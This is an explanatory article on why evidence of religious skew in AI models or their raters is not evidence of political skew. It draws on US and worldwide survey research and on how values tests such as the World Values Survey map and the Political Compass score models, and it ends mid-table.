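# Religious Skew and Political Skew in AI: Why One Is Not Evidence of the Other

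## What does it mean to call an AI model secular or left-wing?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask these chatbots about subjects such as grief, marriage, abortion and taxes, and an answer can be closer to one religious, moral or political outlook than to another. Critics often describe the models, or the people who help train them, as "secular and left-wing". The phrase combines a claim about religion with a claim about politics, and the two need separate evidence.

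A user might complain that a chatbot "was trained by godless leftists." "Godless" literally describes belief, but many listeners will also hear a claim about morals, such as that the trainers see nothing wrong with abortion or sex outside marriage. "Leftists" might mean that the trainers want higher taxes and more public spending, support a left-of-centre party, or hold liberal views on family and sexuality. These are all claims about the trainers, but the user is presumably annoyed by something the chatbot wrote, so the complaint also assumes that the trainers' outlook passed into the model's answers. That assumption could be false even if the description of the trainers were accurate, and devout trainers could produce a model that never mentions God.

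### Four traits and the questions that measure them

Religiosity is how much a person believes, practises and values religion. Scholars often divide religion into belief, belonging and practice. Belonging, or religious affiliation, is the religion or denomination a person names, including none. It does not always match belief or practice, since a person can identify as Catholic and never go to Mass, or name no religion and pray every night. Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Topline* (2025) lists the questions from a large US survey that covers all three. For belief, Pew asks "Do you believe in God or a universal spirit?" It also asks for the person's present religion and, to measure practice, how often they attend services other than weddings and funerals. The question closest to religiosity as a whole is probably "How important is religion in your life?"

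Moral traditionalism is support for inherited norms on sexuality, family, authority and life issues such as abortion. One item on it in the 2000 American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, asked respondents how far they agreed that "the newer lifestyles are contributing to the breakdown of our society." Mebane (2001) reproduces the item in the codebook entry *New morals are causing society breakdown*.

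Even this trait is less unified than its name suggests. In *Morality and Politics*, a report to the overseers of the same survey programme, Stoker (1987) objected that the usual items combine at least two positions: support for traditional family values and tolerance of people who live differently. Stoker also separated the judgment that a practice is immoral from the wish to have the law restrict it. This distinction matters for abortion because Pew asks whether it should be legal, so a person who thinks abortion is wrong but would not ban it gives the permissive answer.

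Economic left-right position covers views on redistribution, regulation and the size of government. Pew's item offers a choice between a smaller government providing fewer services and a bigger one providing more. Political scientists commonly score economic position separately from cultural questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places parties on an economic axis from left to right and a socio-cultural axis from "Green/Alternative/Liberal" to "Traditional/Authoritarian/Nationalist". A party that defends both the welfare state and the traditional family would be on the left of the economic axis and at the traditional end of the socio-cultural one.

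Partisanship is identification with a political party. Pew asks, "In politics today, do you consider yourself a…", and then asks people who name neither major party which one they lean towards. Pew separately asks people to place their political views between very conservative and very liberal. Each respondent decides what those labels cover, so one may call herself conservative because of her views on abortion and another because of her views on taxes.

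Some well-known measures deliberately combine several of these traits. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since the early 1980s, publishes a cultural map with two axes. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) says the traditional-secular axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. *Cultural Map of the World* (2009), a summary on Michael Nugent's website, also lists deference to authority, national pride and rejection of divorce and abortion at the traditional end. The survival-self-expression axis runs from concern with economic and physical security to personal autonomy and tolerance. Neither axis measures economic left-right position.

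### What the words can mean for a model

Survey definitions written for people do not apply directly to an AI model, because it doesn't attend services or vote. A researcher can examine a model's answers to questions about God or the minimum wage, find which group's survey answers are closest to the model's, or examine the advice it gives. Any of these might justify calling the model "secular" or "left-wing", but they are different findings.

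A model might also be called secular because of what it leaves out, a possibility that applies especially to religion. An answer to a grieving widow might suggest friends, a therapist and a daily walk, but never a priest or a prayer, without saying anything against religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) call a model's systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective omissive bias, and they contrast their method with tests that look for the presence of a political leaning. Omission is hard to measure because every answer leaves out nearly everything. The researchers therefore needed an outside standard for which omissions matter, so they surveyed ordinary Americans on whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to particular questions.

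### How a model acquires its values

Developers first train a model to predict text from a large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It predicts that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. A model may also pick up some of that text's assumptions about God, the family or the state.

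Two further kinds of training follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the target is a ranking of possible answers instead of one good answer. The rankings traditionally come from raters, or annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge AI answers or label text. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) outlines the standard method, in which a second neural network learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Other methods of training on human feedback skip the scoring network and use the pairs directly.

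Raters could therefore influence a model's outlook, though they may not be the main influence. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances of several small open models through both kinds of training. Training on example answers generally set those stances, and ordinary preference training changed them little, partly because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed almost the same values. Preference training did change the models' stances when the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed clearly different values. They did not try to measure the effect of pretraining.

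Developers also write rules for their models' behaviour and train towards them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses. A model therefore does some of the judging in modern training, and it has no denomination or party to report. The rules also don't reliably predict how a trained model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rulebook as partly a target, and says that training can lag behind it, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or carry over to new situations in unintended ways. When OpenAI reorganised the rulebook around five values in October 2026, it again acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's report *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

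So "trained by" in the invented complaint could refer to the people who wrote the pretraining text, the people who wrote example answers, the raters, or the staff who draft the rules. These are mostly different people, and a survey of one group gives no direct information about the others.

### Skew, and compared with whom?

Skew is a measured difference between a model or rater pool and a stated comparison population. Without that population, the word has no definite meaning. Suppose 40 percent of the raters in a pool call religion very important in their lives. The same pool skews religious compared with a country where 20 percent of adults say this, and secular compared with a country where 70 percent do. Whether a model or pool is "left-wing" also depends on the comparison, because the political centre differs between countries.

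A good comparison population is one that researchers have measured. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 36,908 US adults for its religion study, so US adults are a convenient choice for American critics. A company with customers worldwide might reasonably prefer the world's adults or its own users. But it cannot sensibly judge which skew is larger if it compares its raters' religion with the world's and their politics with America's.

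Researchers can partly correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches a population on chosen traits. If 10 of 100 raters attend services weekly but 25 percent of the population does, each weekly attender counts as 2.5 people and each of the other 90 as about 0.83. Weighting guarantees a match only on the traits the researcher includes in the calculation.

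### Correlation and statistical control

Whether religious and political skews travel together is a question about correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. Squaring the correlation gives R squared, the share of variance explained, which is the portion of people's differences on one measure that the other accounts for statistically. Squaring shrinks most correlations considerably: 0.5 becomes 0.25, or 25 percent. (Where an analyst uses several measures to predict one outcome, R squared is the share they explain jointly.)

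An invented population of 200 people illustrates this. Half are religious and half are not. The population is also split evenly between Party A and Party B, and religious people lean towards Party A. The table shows how many people want a smaller government.

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Party B | 6 of 30 | 14 of 70 |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

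The bottom row shows a gap of 24 points between religious and non-religious people. The correlation is 0.24, so religiosity accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in views on government (R squared). Someone who knew only whether a person was religious could guess that person's view correctly 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin.

Controlling for a variable means comparing people who are alike on it, to see whether another variable still makes a difference. In Party A, 80 percent of religious people and 80 percent of non-religious people want a smaller government. In Party B, the figure is 20 percent for both groups. Once we control for party, religiosity makes no difference to economic views in this population.

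Controlling for party does not show what causes what. Religion may have led some of these people to join Party A, which then shaped their economic views. Comparing people within each party would hide that influence. A correlation among individual Americans also need not hold among countries, people who do online rating work, or AI models, which acquire their tendencies by a quite different process.

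### Three forms of the conflation

Now suppose a company recruits 100 non-religious raters from the invented population, 50 from each party. They are typical of non-religious people in their party, so 40 raters from Party A and 10 from Party B will want a smaller government. That is 50 percent of the pool, the same share as in the whole population, so the pool has no economic skew even though it is entirely secular.

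A critic who surveyed only these raters' religion and concluded that they were left-wing would be making the most familiar form of the conflation, inferring one skew from evidence of the other. A critic could also make the reverse inference, from a model's left-leaning answers on tax to a supposed hostility to faith. Such reasoning has some support, because the two traits are correlated in the population. If the company had picked its 100 non-religious raters at random, without regard to party, one would expect about 38 of them to want a smaller government, 12 fewer than among 100 people from the general population. But that figure is an expected average that depends on how the company recruited, and asking the raters directly about economics would make it unnecessary.

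A test can also conflate religion and politics by scoring them on one scale. For example, a conservatism score might award one point for believing in God and one for wanting a smaller government. A devout socialist and an atheist who wants to abolish most taxes would both score one out of two and look like moderates. If a model scores low, the total alone doesn't show how much of the low score comes from its answers on religion and how much from its answers on economics. The low score therefore isn't proof that secular and left-wing answers go together, because the scale itself combines them.

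Finally, a developer may fix one skew believing that this fixes the other. The company with the 100 raters has already balanced them by party, and a manager might conclude that the pool now represents the public, although it contains no religious people. Similarly, a written rule to present both parties' arguments on contested policies could balance a model's answers on taxation without changing its advice to the widow. Training a model to mention prayer and clergy where they are relevant would not necessarily change what it writes about the minimum wage.

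## Do religiosity, moral traditionalism and left-right politics go together in people?

In the United States, religious people are more likely than non-religious people to hold traditional moral views and to support the Republican Party. The link is moderate and varies widely with race and how closely a person follows politics. Worldwide, traditional moral views are almost unrelated to right-wing economic views. In the countries where the two are connected, traditionalists lean left on economics more often than right.

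### Religion and party in the United States

In Pew Research Center's 2023-24 religion survey, 46 percent of the public were Democrats and 46 percent were Republicans, counting people who lean towards a party (*Religion, partisanship and ideology*). Atheists were 82 percent Democratic and agnostics 76 percent, while Latter-day Saints were 73 percent Republican and evangelical Protestants 70 percent. These four groups fit the stereotype that religious people are on the right and nonreligious people are on the left, but 72 percent of members of historically Black Protestant churches were Democrats, as were 62 percent of Hindus.

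Party preference also differs by race among people who share a religion. Sixty percent of White Catholics favoured the Republicans, while 54 percent of Hispanic Catholics favoured the Democrats. Eighty percent of White evangelicals were Republican, compared with 58 percent of Hispanic evangelicals.

Those figures concern affiliation. To measure religiosity, Pew combined four answers: how often a person prays, how often they attend services, how important religion is in their life, and how firmly they believe in God or a universal spirit. Pew scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and counted a total of 7 or 8 as high and 0 or 1 as low.

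| | High religiosity | Low religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| White adults | 77% Republican | 68% Democratic |
| Hispanic adults | 48% Republican, 40% Democratic | 68% Democratic |
| Black adults | about 75% Democratic | about 75% Democratic |

Knowing how religious someone is helps a lot in guessing a White American's party, but is almost useless for a Black American's. Critics do have some support in the right-hand column, where people with low religiosity mostly favoured the Democrats in all three groups. Devout people's preferences, in the left-hand column, varied much more between groups, so inferring that a devout person is on the right is riskier than inferring that a non-religious person supports the Democrats.

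Polling for the 2026 midterm elections shows much the same divisions. In Pew Research Center's *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (2026), atheist voters preferred Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 81 percent to 9, and Black Protestants did so by 74 to 6. White evangelicals preferred Republicans by 73 to 12. Among voters who described their religion as "nothing in particular," 48 percent chose the Democrat, 22 percent the Republican, and 29 percent another candidate or neither. Axios' *Religious "nones" shatter white evangelical dominance at the polls* (2026) reports preliminary polling of people who voted, in which 78 percent of all religiously unaffiliated voters supported Democrats, up from 70 percent in 2024.

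### Religious Democrats and non-religious Republicans

In the same survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be highly religious, but both parties had members at each end of the religiosity scale. Pew Research Center's *Religiousness varies a lot by race among Democrats, relatively little among Republicans* (2025) reports that 40 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats scored high, while 14 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats scored low.

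One can work out roughly how strong the overall link is. Of the four questions, the one about God separates the parties most: 66 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats believe with absolute certainty. Because the two parties are the same size in this survey, those shares imply a correlation of about 0.25 between certain belief and being a Republican. Belief then accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in party. Someone who guessed "Republican" for every certain believer and "Democrat" for everyone else would be right 62 or 63 times in 100. With monthly attendance in place of belief, the correlation drops to about 0.18. (This leaves out people who lean to neither party, and the full scale would probably predict somewhat better than a yes-or-no split.)

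Race accounts for much of the variation in religiosity among Democrats, and the image of Democrats as secular mostly fits White Democrats. On Pew's scale, 74 percent of Black Democrats had at least medium-high religiosity, compared with 26 percent of White Democrats. The share among Black Democrats was also higher than in any racial group of Republicans.

Non-religious people are politically mixed too. The polling institute PRRI (2026) surveyed 40,000 adults and found that 34 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans had no religion. But only 34 percent of people with no religion called themselves Democrats, and 14 percent called themselves Republicans. Most of the rest were independents, supported another party or had no party. (Pew's Democratic shares are higher partly because it assigns most independents to the party they lean towards.) Among atheists, 70 percent called themselves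 liberal. Among people whose religion was "nothing in particular", 34 percent called themselves liberal and 22 percent conservative.

In *America the secular?*, the political scientists Campbell and Layman (2025) explain this variety by distinguishing "secular" people from "nonreligious" ones. A secular person has a worldview of their own and turns to science and philosophy for truth, while a nonreligious person merely lacks a religion. Campbell and Layman classify 27 percent of Americans as secular, 18 percent as having neither a religion nor a secular worldview, and 14 percent as having a secular worldview while belonging to a religious community. The distinction helps explain why a fairly large number of nonreligious voters supported Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024.

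Deseret News (2026) reported an analysis by the political scientist Ryan Burge in which the share of Republican voters who never attend church had doubled, from 10 to 21 percent. In the same analysis, the religious gap between the parties was wider than ever, with 35 percent of Trump's 2024 voters attending weekly, compared with 17 percent of Kamala Harris's. Both trends are possible if attendance falls in both parties but faster among Democrats.

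Religious identity can also be associated with party among people who never attend services. White Americans who name a religion but never attend were 47 percent Republican and 37 percent Democratic in 2024, according to Burge in *Why Never-Attending Christians And Atheists Are Worlds Apart*. In 2008, just under 50 percent of this group were Democrats and about 35 percent were Republicans. A survey that asked only about attendance would group these people with atheists, who lean heavily Democratic.

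Supporters of each party also disagree with one another on moral questions. Pew Research Center's *Views on Religion, the Bible, Evolution and Social Issues* (2014) compared Americans grouped by political outlook. In a highly religious, Democratic-leaning group that Pew called the Faith and Family Left, 91 percent thought belief in God was necessary for morality, 55 percent opposed same-sex marriage and 54 percent thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. The Republican-leaning Young Outsiders held nearly opposite views. In that group, 70 percent thought morality did not require belief in God, 68 percent supported same-sex marriage and 58 percent supported legal abortion. Opinion on some of these subjects has changed since 2014, so the exact shares are out of date, but they show that party can be a poor guide to a person's moral views.

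### The link is strongest among people who follow politics

The American pattern has two broad explanations. Religious belief and political conservatism might have a natural affinity, so people who hold one drift towards the other. Or people might learn from politicians and commentators that the two belong together. Malka, Lelkes and colleagues (2012) compared these explanations in *The association of religiosity and political conservatism* by asking whether the link depends on how much political discussion a person takes in.

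The researchers pooled national surveys of Americans from 1996 to 2008. The sample was 7,056 people, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The surveys covered respondents' religiosity, denomination and party, their positions on issues like gun control and immigration, and their political engagement, such as whether they followed political news. The researchers then examined the link between religiosity and conservatism separately for more and less engaged people. If the affinity were natural, we would expect it in both groups.

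Malka and colleagues report that religiosity went with conservative positions on a wide range of subjects among people who were highly engaged in politics. The association was generally weaker or absent among the less engaged. The subjects on which it appeared also differed between ethnic and religious groups, which is hard to explain if religion pushes everyone in the same political direction.

In a summary for general readers, Malka suggested that the relation would probably differ if Americans heard different political messages, and that human psychology may contain no lasting link between religiosity and conservatism. The data are consistent with that view but do not establish it. They are observational, and people who follow the news may differ in other ways from people who don't. People with little interest in politics may also answer political questions more carelessly, and careless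 answers weaken any correlation. The surveys end in 2008, and American parties have changed a good deal since.

The result may explain why so many people think "secular" and "left-wing" describe the same thing. People who regularly write or argue about politics are highly engaged and probably know others who are, and the two traits do tend to go together among highly politically engaged people.

### What remains after controlling for politics

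If religiosity and politics were the same thing, controlling for one would leave nothing for the other to predict. Researchers have tested this on moral values and climate change, with different results.

Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, measured values using Moral Foundations Theory. In this theory, loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" values, which hold groups together, while care and fairness are "individualizing" values, which protect individuals. Binding values overlap with moral traditionalism, especially in respect for authority, although loyalty to a group is broader than support for inherited norms.

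Ståhl ran four surveys. In two small ones, American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, rated how religious they were from 0 to 100. In two much larger ones, Ståhl compared Americans and Swedes who said there is a God with those who said there is not. For each survey, Ståhl calculated how much of the variance in binding values religion accounted for, before and after controlling for political orientation.

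| Ståhl's survey | Participants | Variance explained by religion | With politics controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 179 Americans | 32% | 17% |
| 1B | 250 Americans | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 2,131 Americans and Swedes | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 2,062 Americans and Swedes | 11.2% | 9.4% |

In survey 1B, controlling for politics reduced R squared from .22 to .11, so half of the apparent effect of religiosity overlapped with politics. (Both figures adjust for people's tendency to present themselves favourably. Without either adjustment, R squared was .26.) In the larger surveys, the apparent effect shrank by only about a fifth. Those surveys measured belief in God instead of religiosity in general, and half of their participants lived in Sweden, so it's unclear which difference matters. In all four surveys, religion still predicted binding values among people with the same political orientation.

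In Ståhl's two large surveys, belief accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in how much people valued care and fairness. There is therefore little reason to expect a pool of atheists to care less about harm than a pool of believers, though it would probably give less weight to authority and sanctity.

Even the link between disbelief and binding values may come from upbringing, which could shape both, rather than from belief itself. Ståhl also asked participants whether people in their childhood communities had attended services and made sacrifices for their religion. When Ståhl controlled for this and for how dangerous participants thought the world was, disbelief accounted for only about 3 percent of the variance in binding values in survey 2.

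Belief in God can also matter politically among people with no religious affiliation. Nautilus' *Does Belief in God, not Political Party, Drive Conservatism?* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Philip Schwadel on unaffiliated Americans who believe in God. Many of them resembled religious believers across 16 measures, including abortion, capital punishment and welfare spending, even when Schwadel controlled for party. Since welfare spending is an economic issue, this is some evidence that belief can go with economic views independently of partisanship. It also suggests that researchers who ask raters only for their religious affiliation could misjudge the politics of those who answer "none".

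Political orientation accounted for nearly all of the difference between believers in God and non-believers in distress about climate change. Nezlek and Cypryańska (2022), in *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, measured this distress in samples of students and of adults in both the United States and Poland, each with about 600 to 1,200 people. Believers were less distressed than non-believers in all four samples. Among American adults, believers averaged 3.08 and non-believers 3.79 on a question about worry for the future, on a scale from 1 to 5. Once the researchers controlled for political orientation, the averages were 3.21 and 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

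The Polish students were a partial exception, as the gaps between believers and non-believers shrank but did not always disappear. Believers were still less likely to feel that climate change made the future hopeless. Nezlek and Cypryańska conclude that religious opposition to climate action comes from the growing overlap of faith with conservative politics, not from anything inherent in belief. This goes somewhat beyond what controlling for politics can show, since religion may have helped make some of these people conservative.

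Believers in this study were more conservative than non-believers, but on average they were not conservative. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), believing American adults averaged 4.04, almost exactly the middle, while non-believers averaged 2.31. Among American students, even the believers averaged slightly on the liberal side, at 3.56.

Religion keeps its effect on binding values but loses it on climate, possibly because authority and sanctity are much closer than climate policy to what churches teach. Parties disagree about climate regulation, and religious teaching rarely settles the question. If this is right, a person's religiosity should be most informative about moral subjects and least about policies that people know mainly through party politics.

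### Moral and economic views around the world

Most of the evidence so far comes from one country with two large parties. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, tested whether the same views go together elsewhere. They used 229 national samples from the World Values Survey, the project behind the cultural map, covering 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014.

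The researchers used three measures of cultural conservatism: views on abortion and homosexuality, on immigration, and on women's role in the workforce. They used two measures of economic conservatism: views on income inequality and government provision for people, and on private or public ownership of business. Pairing each cultural measure with each economic one gave six correlations in each nation. If conservatism were one dimension, most of these correlations should have been positive.

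On average, all six correlations were slightly negative. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7 to 21 percent of nations and significantly negative in 34 to 58 percent. In many countries, therefore, people who disapproved of abortion or opposed immigration were a little more likely than others to want redistribution or public ownership.

The negative relation is weak, and weakest for moral traditionalism, the kind of conservatism closest to religion. When Malka and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education and income, views on abortion and homosexuality had no detectable relation to views on inequality and welfare across the 99 nations. Their relation to views on public ownership stayed slightly negative. In a typical country, moral traditionalism seems to predict very little about a person's economic views, and sometimes to predict the opposite of what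 an American would expect.

The correlations may be small partly because the questions were crude. The researchers averaged two questions, on inequality and government provision, into one score, though the average correlation between them was only 0.22. Random error in such a score pulls its correlations with other measures towards zero, so the true relations could be stronger than the measured ones. But random error alone would not turn a positive relation into a negative one in so many countries.

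The study did not measure religiosity, so it does not directly test whether devout people are on the economic left or right. It does test part of the usual reasoning, which is that religious people tend to hold traditional morals and that people with traditional morals tend to be on the economic right. The study found the second link in only a minority of countries.

In formerly communist countries, the correlations were negative in 52 to 84 percent of cases and hardly ever positive. Malka and colleagues suggest that people there who value order and stability may be drawn to the economic equality promoted under communism. In other countries, the results were more evenly mixed, although negative correlations still outnumbered positive ones for immigration and women's work. The relation was flat or slightly positive among politically engaged citizens of developed countries with relatively permissive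 sexual morals, and slightly negative among almost everyone else.

This resembles the earlier American finding on religiosity and has a similar explanation. Parties in many developed countries combine traditional morals with free markets, and people who follow politics learn the combination, but many voters do not share it. Researchers have found a large group of voters in Western Europe, called "left authoritarians", who hold right-wing cultural views and left-wing economic ones, a combination that parties there have tended not to offer. In such a country, cultural and economic views would fall along a single left-right dimension in a sample of party manifestos but not in a sample of voters.

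Religious people may still place themselves on the right in many of these countries. Nezlek and Cypryańska cite earlier research using the World Values Survey that found religious people to be more conservative worldwide. This is compatible with the results on economics, since a woman who calls herself right-wing because she opposes abortion may still want higher pensions.

### The case for a single dimension

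Some psychologists think that conservatism has a common core. In the 1950s, Theodor Adorno and colleagues argued that a person's political, economic and social convictions often form one pattern rooted in personality. John Jost and colleagues revived the idea in 2003. In their account, some people have a stronger need than others to reduce uncertainty and manage threat. Traditional morals offer such people familiar rules, and resistance to redistribution protects the existing economic order, so moral and economic conservatism should both attract them. Religion would fit the same account, since it also offers certainty.

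Personality research gives the idea some support. Ksiazkiewicz (2019) notes that politically conservative people tend to score lower on openness to experience and higher on conscientiousness, and that other studies have linked the same two traits to religiosity. If a few stable traits contribute to both, American party history doesn't fully explain the correlation between religion and politics.

People's ratings of their own politics also look one-dimensional. In Ståhl's larger surveys, American and Swedish participants rated how liberal or conservative they were on social issues and, separately, on economic issues. The two ratings correlated at 0.80 in one survey and 0.77 in the other, so each rating accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in the other. Both correlations are much higher than the worldwide results would suggest. Ståhl averaged the two ratings into a single score, which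 was reasonable given how strongly they correlated.

American parties have become more divided by religion. PRRI found that the share of white evangelical Protestants who called themselves Republicans rose from 43 percent in 2013 to 66 percent in 2025. The share rose from 30 to 47 percent among other white Protestants and from 29 to 45 percent among white Catholics. Over the same years, the share of atheists who identified as Democrats rose from 42 to 52 percent, and the share who identified as liberal rose from 59 to 70 percent. These changes suggest that religion and party are closer to a single dimension than they were a decade ago, at least for these groups, and that studies using older data may understate the link.

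Malka and colleagues tested the psychological argument directly, and their worldwide data support only part of it. They measured the need for security and certainty by asking how much people valued tradition, security and conformity compared with independence and excitement. People with a strong need held more conservative cultural views, as the theory predicts, though some of this agreement is built in because valuing tradition is part of the measure. But they also held more left-wing economic views, probably because a welfare state offers security too. Someone who worries about disorder may also worry about losing a job, and may want the government to guard against both.

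Social class had a similarly divided effect. People with less education and lower incomes were more conservative on cultural questions and more left-wing on economic ones. Both influences make people's views less likely to line up on a single left-right dimension, while the researchers think political discussion makes them more likely to. If so, how closely a person's views fit that dimension would depend on how much political discussion they hear.

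The self-ratings are harder to dismiss, but they measure how people label themselves. A person who thinks of herself as conservative may give that answer for both social and economic issues, whatever she thinks about particular policies. The two questions also differed by only one word, which encourages similar answers. The high correlation is good evidence that many people see themselves as generally liberal or generally conservative, but weaker evidence that their opinions on abortion and taxation are as strongly correlated.

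Party sorting fits the learning explanation at least as well as the psychological one. People's deep need for certainty probably changed little between 2013 and 2025, while the parties and their messages clearly changed. Party identification also shifted more than ideology. In PRRI's figures, the Republican share of white non-evangelical Protestants rose by 17 points, but the share calling themselves conservative rose by only 5. Many of the new Republicans had been independents, so some may have changed their party label without changing their opinions much.

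Some groups also did not sort in the expected direction. Between 2013 and 2025, the Democratic share of Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular" fell slightly, from 30 to 26 percent, while the Republican share rose from 11 to 17 percent. Among Black Protestants, the Democratic share fell from 70 to 59 percent, but the share who called themselves conservative also fell, from 31 to 23 percent.

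## What do the tests given to AI models measure?

Researchers often measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people and using its answers to place it on a chart. Two common choices are the World Values Survey's cultural map, which uses ten indicators, and the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements. Both have two axes, and no axis is based only on questions about religion. A model can therefore score as "secular" or "libertarian" because of its answers on patriotism, obedience or punishment.

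### The World Values Survey map

Each axis of the cultural map uses five indicators. The last column of the table shows how closely each indicator tracked its axis across 65 societies in surveys from 1990 and 1996. These figures come from *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables.

| Axis | Indicator | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|---|
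| Traditional-secular | Importance of God | Very important | 0.91 |
| Traditional-secular | Autonomy index (qualities children should learn) | Obedience and religious faith, not independence and determination | 0.88 |
| Traditional-secular | Abortion | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Traditional-secular | National pride | Very proud | 0.78 |
| Traditional-secular | Greater respect for authority | A good thing | 0.72 |
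| Survival-self-expression | Postmaterialist index (national priorities) | Order and stable prices, not free speech and a say in government | 0.86 |
| Survival-self-expression | Happiness | Not very happy | 0.81 |
| Survival-self-expression | Homosexuality | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Survival-self-expression | Signing a petition | Has not and would not | 0.77 |
| Survival-self-expression | Trust in other people | You have to be very careful | 0.56 |

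Only the question about God is entirely about religion, although the World Values Survey describes the first axis as a measure of the role of religious doctrine. The autonomy index is partly about religion. Respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn, and choosing either obedience or religious faith moves them towards the traditional end. The two count equally, so a respondent who swapped one for the other would get the same score.

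The mixture makes sense for comparing countries, which was the map's original purpose. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, link the axis to the change from agrarian to industrial society. They argue that people in agrarian societies tend to emphasise religion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority together. In one person or one model, some of these can easily appear without the others. An atheist who loves his country, wants more respect for authority and expects children to obey could score well towards the traditional end. A model might answer that it is not proud of its nationality only because it has none, which would move its score towards the secular end whatever it had answered about God.

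Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, group intolerance of homosexuals with intolerance of foreigners and low trust, which they associate with economic insecurity. They group rejection of abortion with rejection of divorce, euthanasia and suicide. The map therefore splits moral traditionalism across its two axes, although many readers would expect attitudes to homosexuality and abortion to be on the same one. If a developer made a model more accepting of homosexuality and changed nothing else, the model would move mainly towards self-expression and might look no more secular than before.

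*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the usual procedure for turning answers into a position on the map. Researchers first put all ten indicators on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the two weighted sums that capture the most variation in people's answers, and a step called rotation lines these sums up with the two groups of indicators. Finally, the researchers stretch and shift the results to fit the published map. In this study the two sums captured 39 percent of the variation in individual answers, so a position on the map leaves out most of the differences between people's answers.

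Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, use a simpler method. They count the four child-rearing qualities separately, which turns the ten indicators into 13 components, and take an equally weighted average of the components on each axis. Only two of the eight components on the traditional-secular axis mention religion (the importance of God, and religious faith as a child-rearing quality), so religion directly supplies a quarter of the "secular" score.

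Neither axis includes an economic question, but both are related to politics at the level of countries. In the 1990s data, people in more traditional societies were more likely to place themselves on the right (a correlation of 0.58), and support for state ownership of business was higher in societies nearer the survival end (0.74). The map would therefore give conflicting answers about the politics of a model near the secular and self-expression ends, since the first position would suggest the left and the second would suggest support for private business. Neither inference is safe, because the correlation with state ownership may partly reflect the number of formerly communist societies in the data, and a relationship among countries need not hold among individuals, as Inglehart and Welzel warn, or among models.

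### The Political Compass and similar tests

The Political Compass quiz gives respondents an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. According to its website, its makers added the social scale in 2001 because a single left-right line misdescribed parties such as France's National Front. They thought the party's economic policies were sometimes to the left of the French Socialists' and that its extremism lay in its social attitudes. For each statement, respondents choose from two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option.

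The website keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out which weights would produce the scores they received. Their formula almost perfectly predicted the scores of other answer sets that they had not used to derive it. In this formula, 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither.

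Very few of the 43 statements are about religion. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) counts five statements in the quiz's religion section and six in its section on sex. Only two of the five are about religion, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces them: "You cannot be moral without being religious" and a statement that a child's school should instil religious values. The other three concern astrology, luck, and whether charity is better than social security. The six on sex include statements on adoption by same-sex couples and on whether openness about sex has gone too far. Another section has a statement on making abortion illegal. Together, the two statements on religion, the six on sex and the one on abortion make nine on religion or religiously charged morals.

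If all nine statements count towards the social score, as their subjects suggest, they make up 21 percent of the statements used to calculate it. Debevc and colleagues found that changing a social statement from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 0.47 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10. The two religion statements could change a model's score by about one point, and all nine by about four. A model could give devout answers to both religion statements and still score as strongly libertarian, so a libertarian score is weak evidence that a model is secular.

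*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which values affect the social score. Twelve models took the Political Compass twice for each of several moral values, once after being told to endorse the value and once after being told to reject it. The table shows the average difference between the two results when models answered in the first person.

| Value endorsed instead of rejected | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
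|---|---|---|
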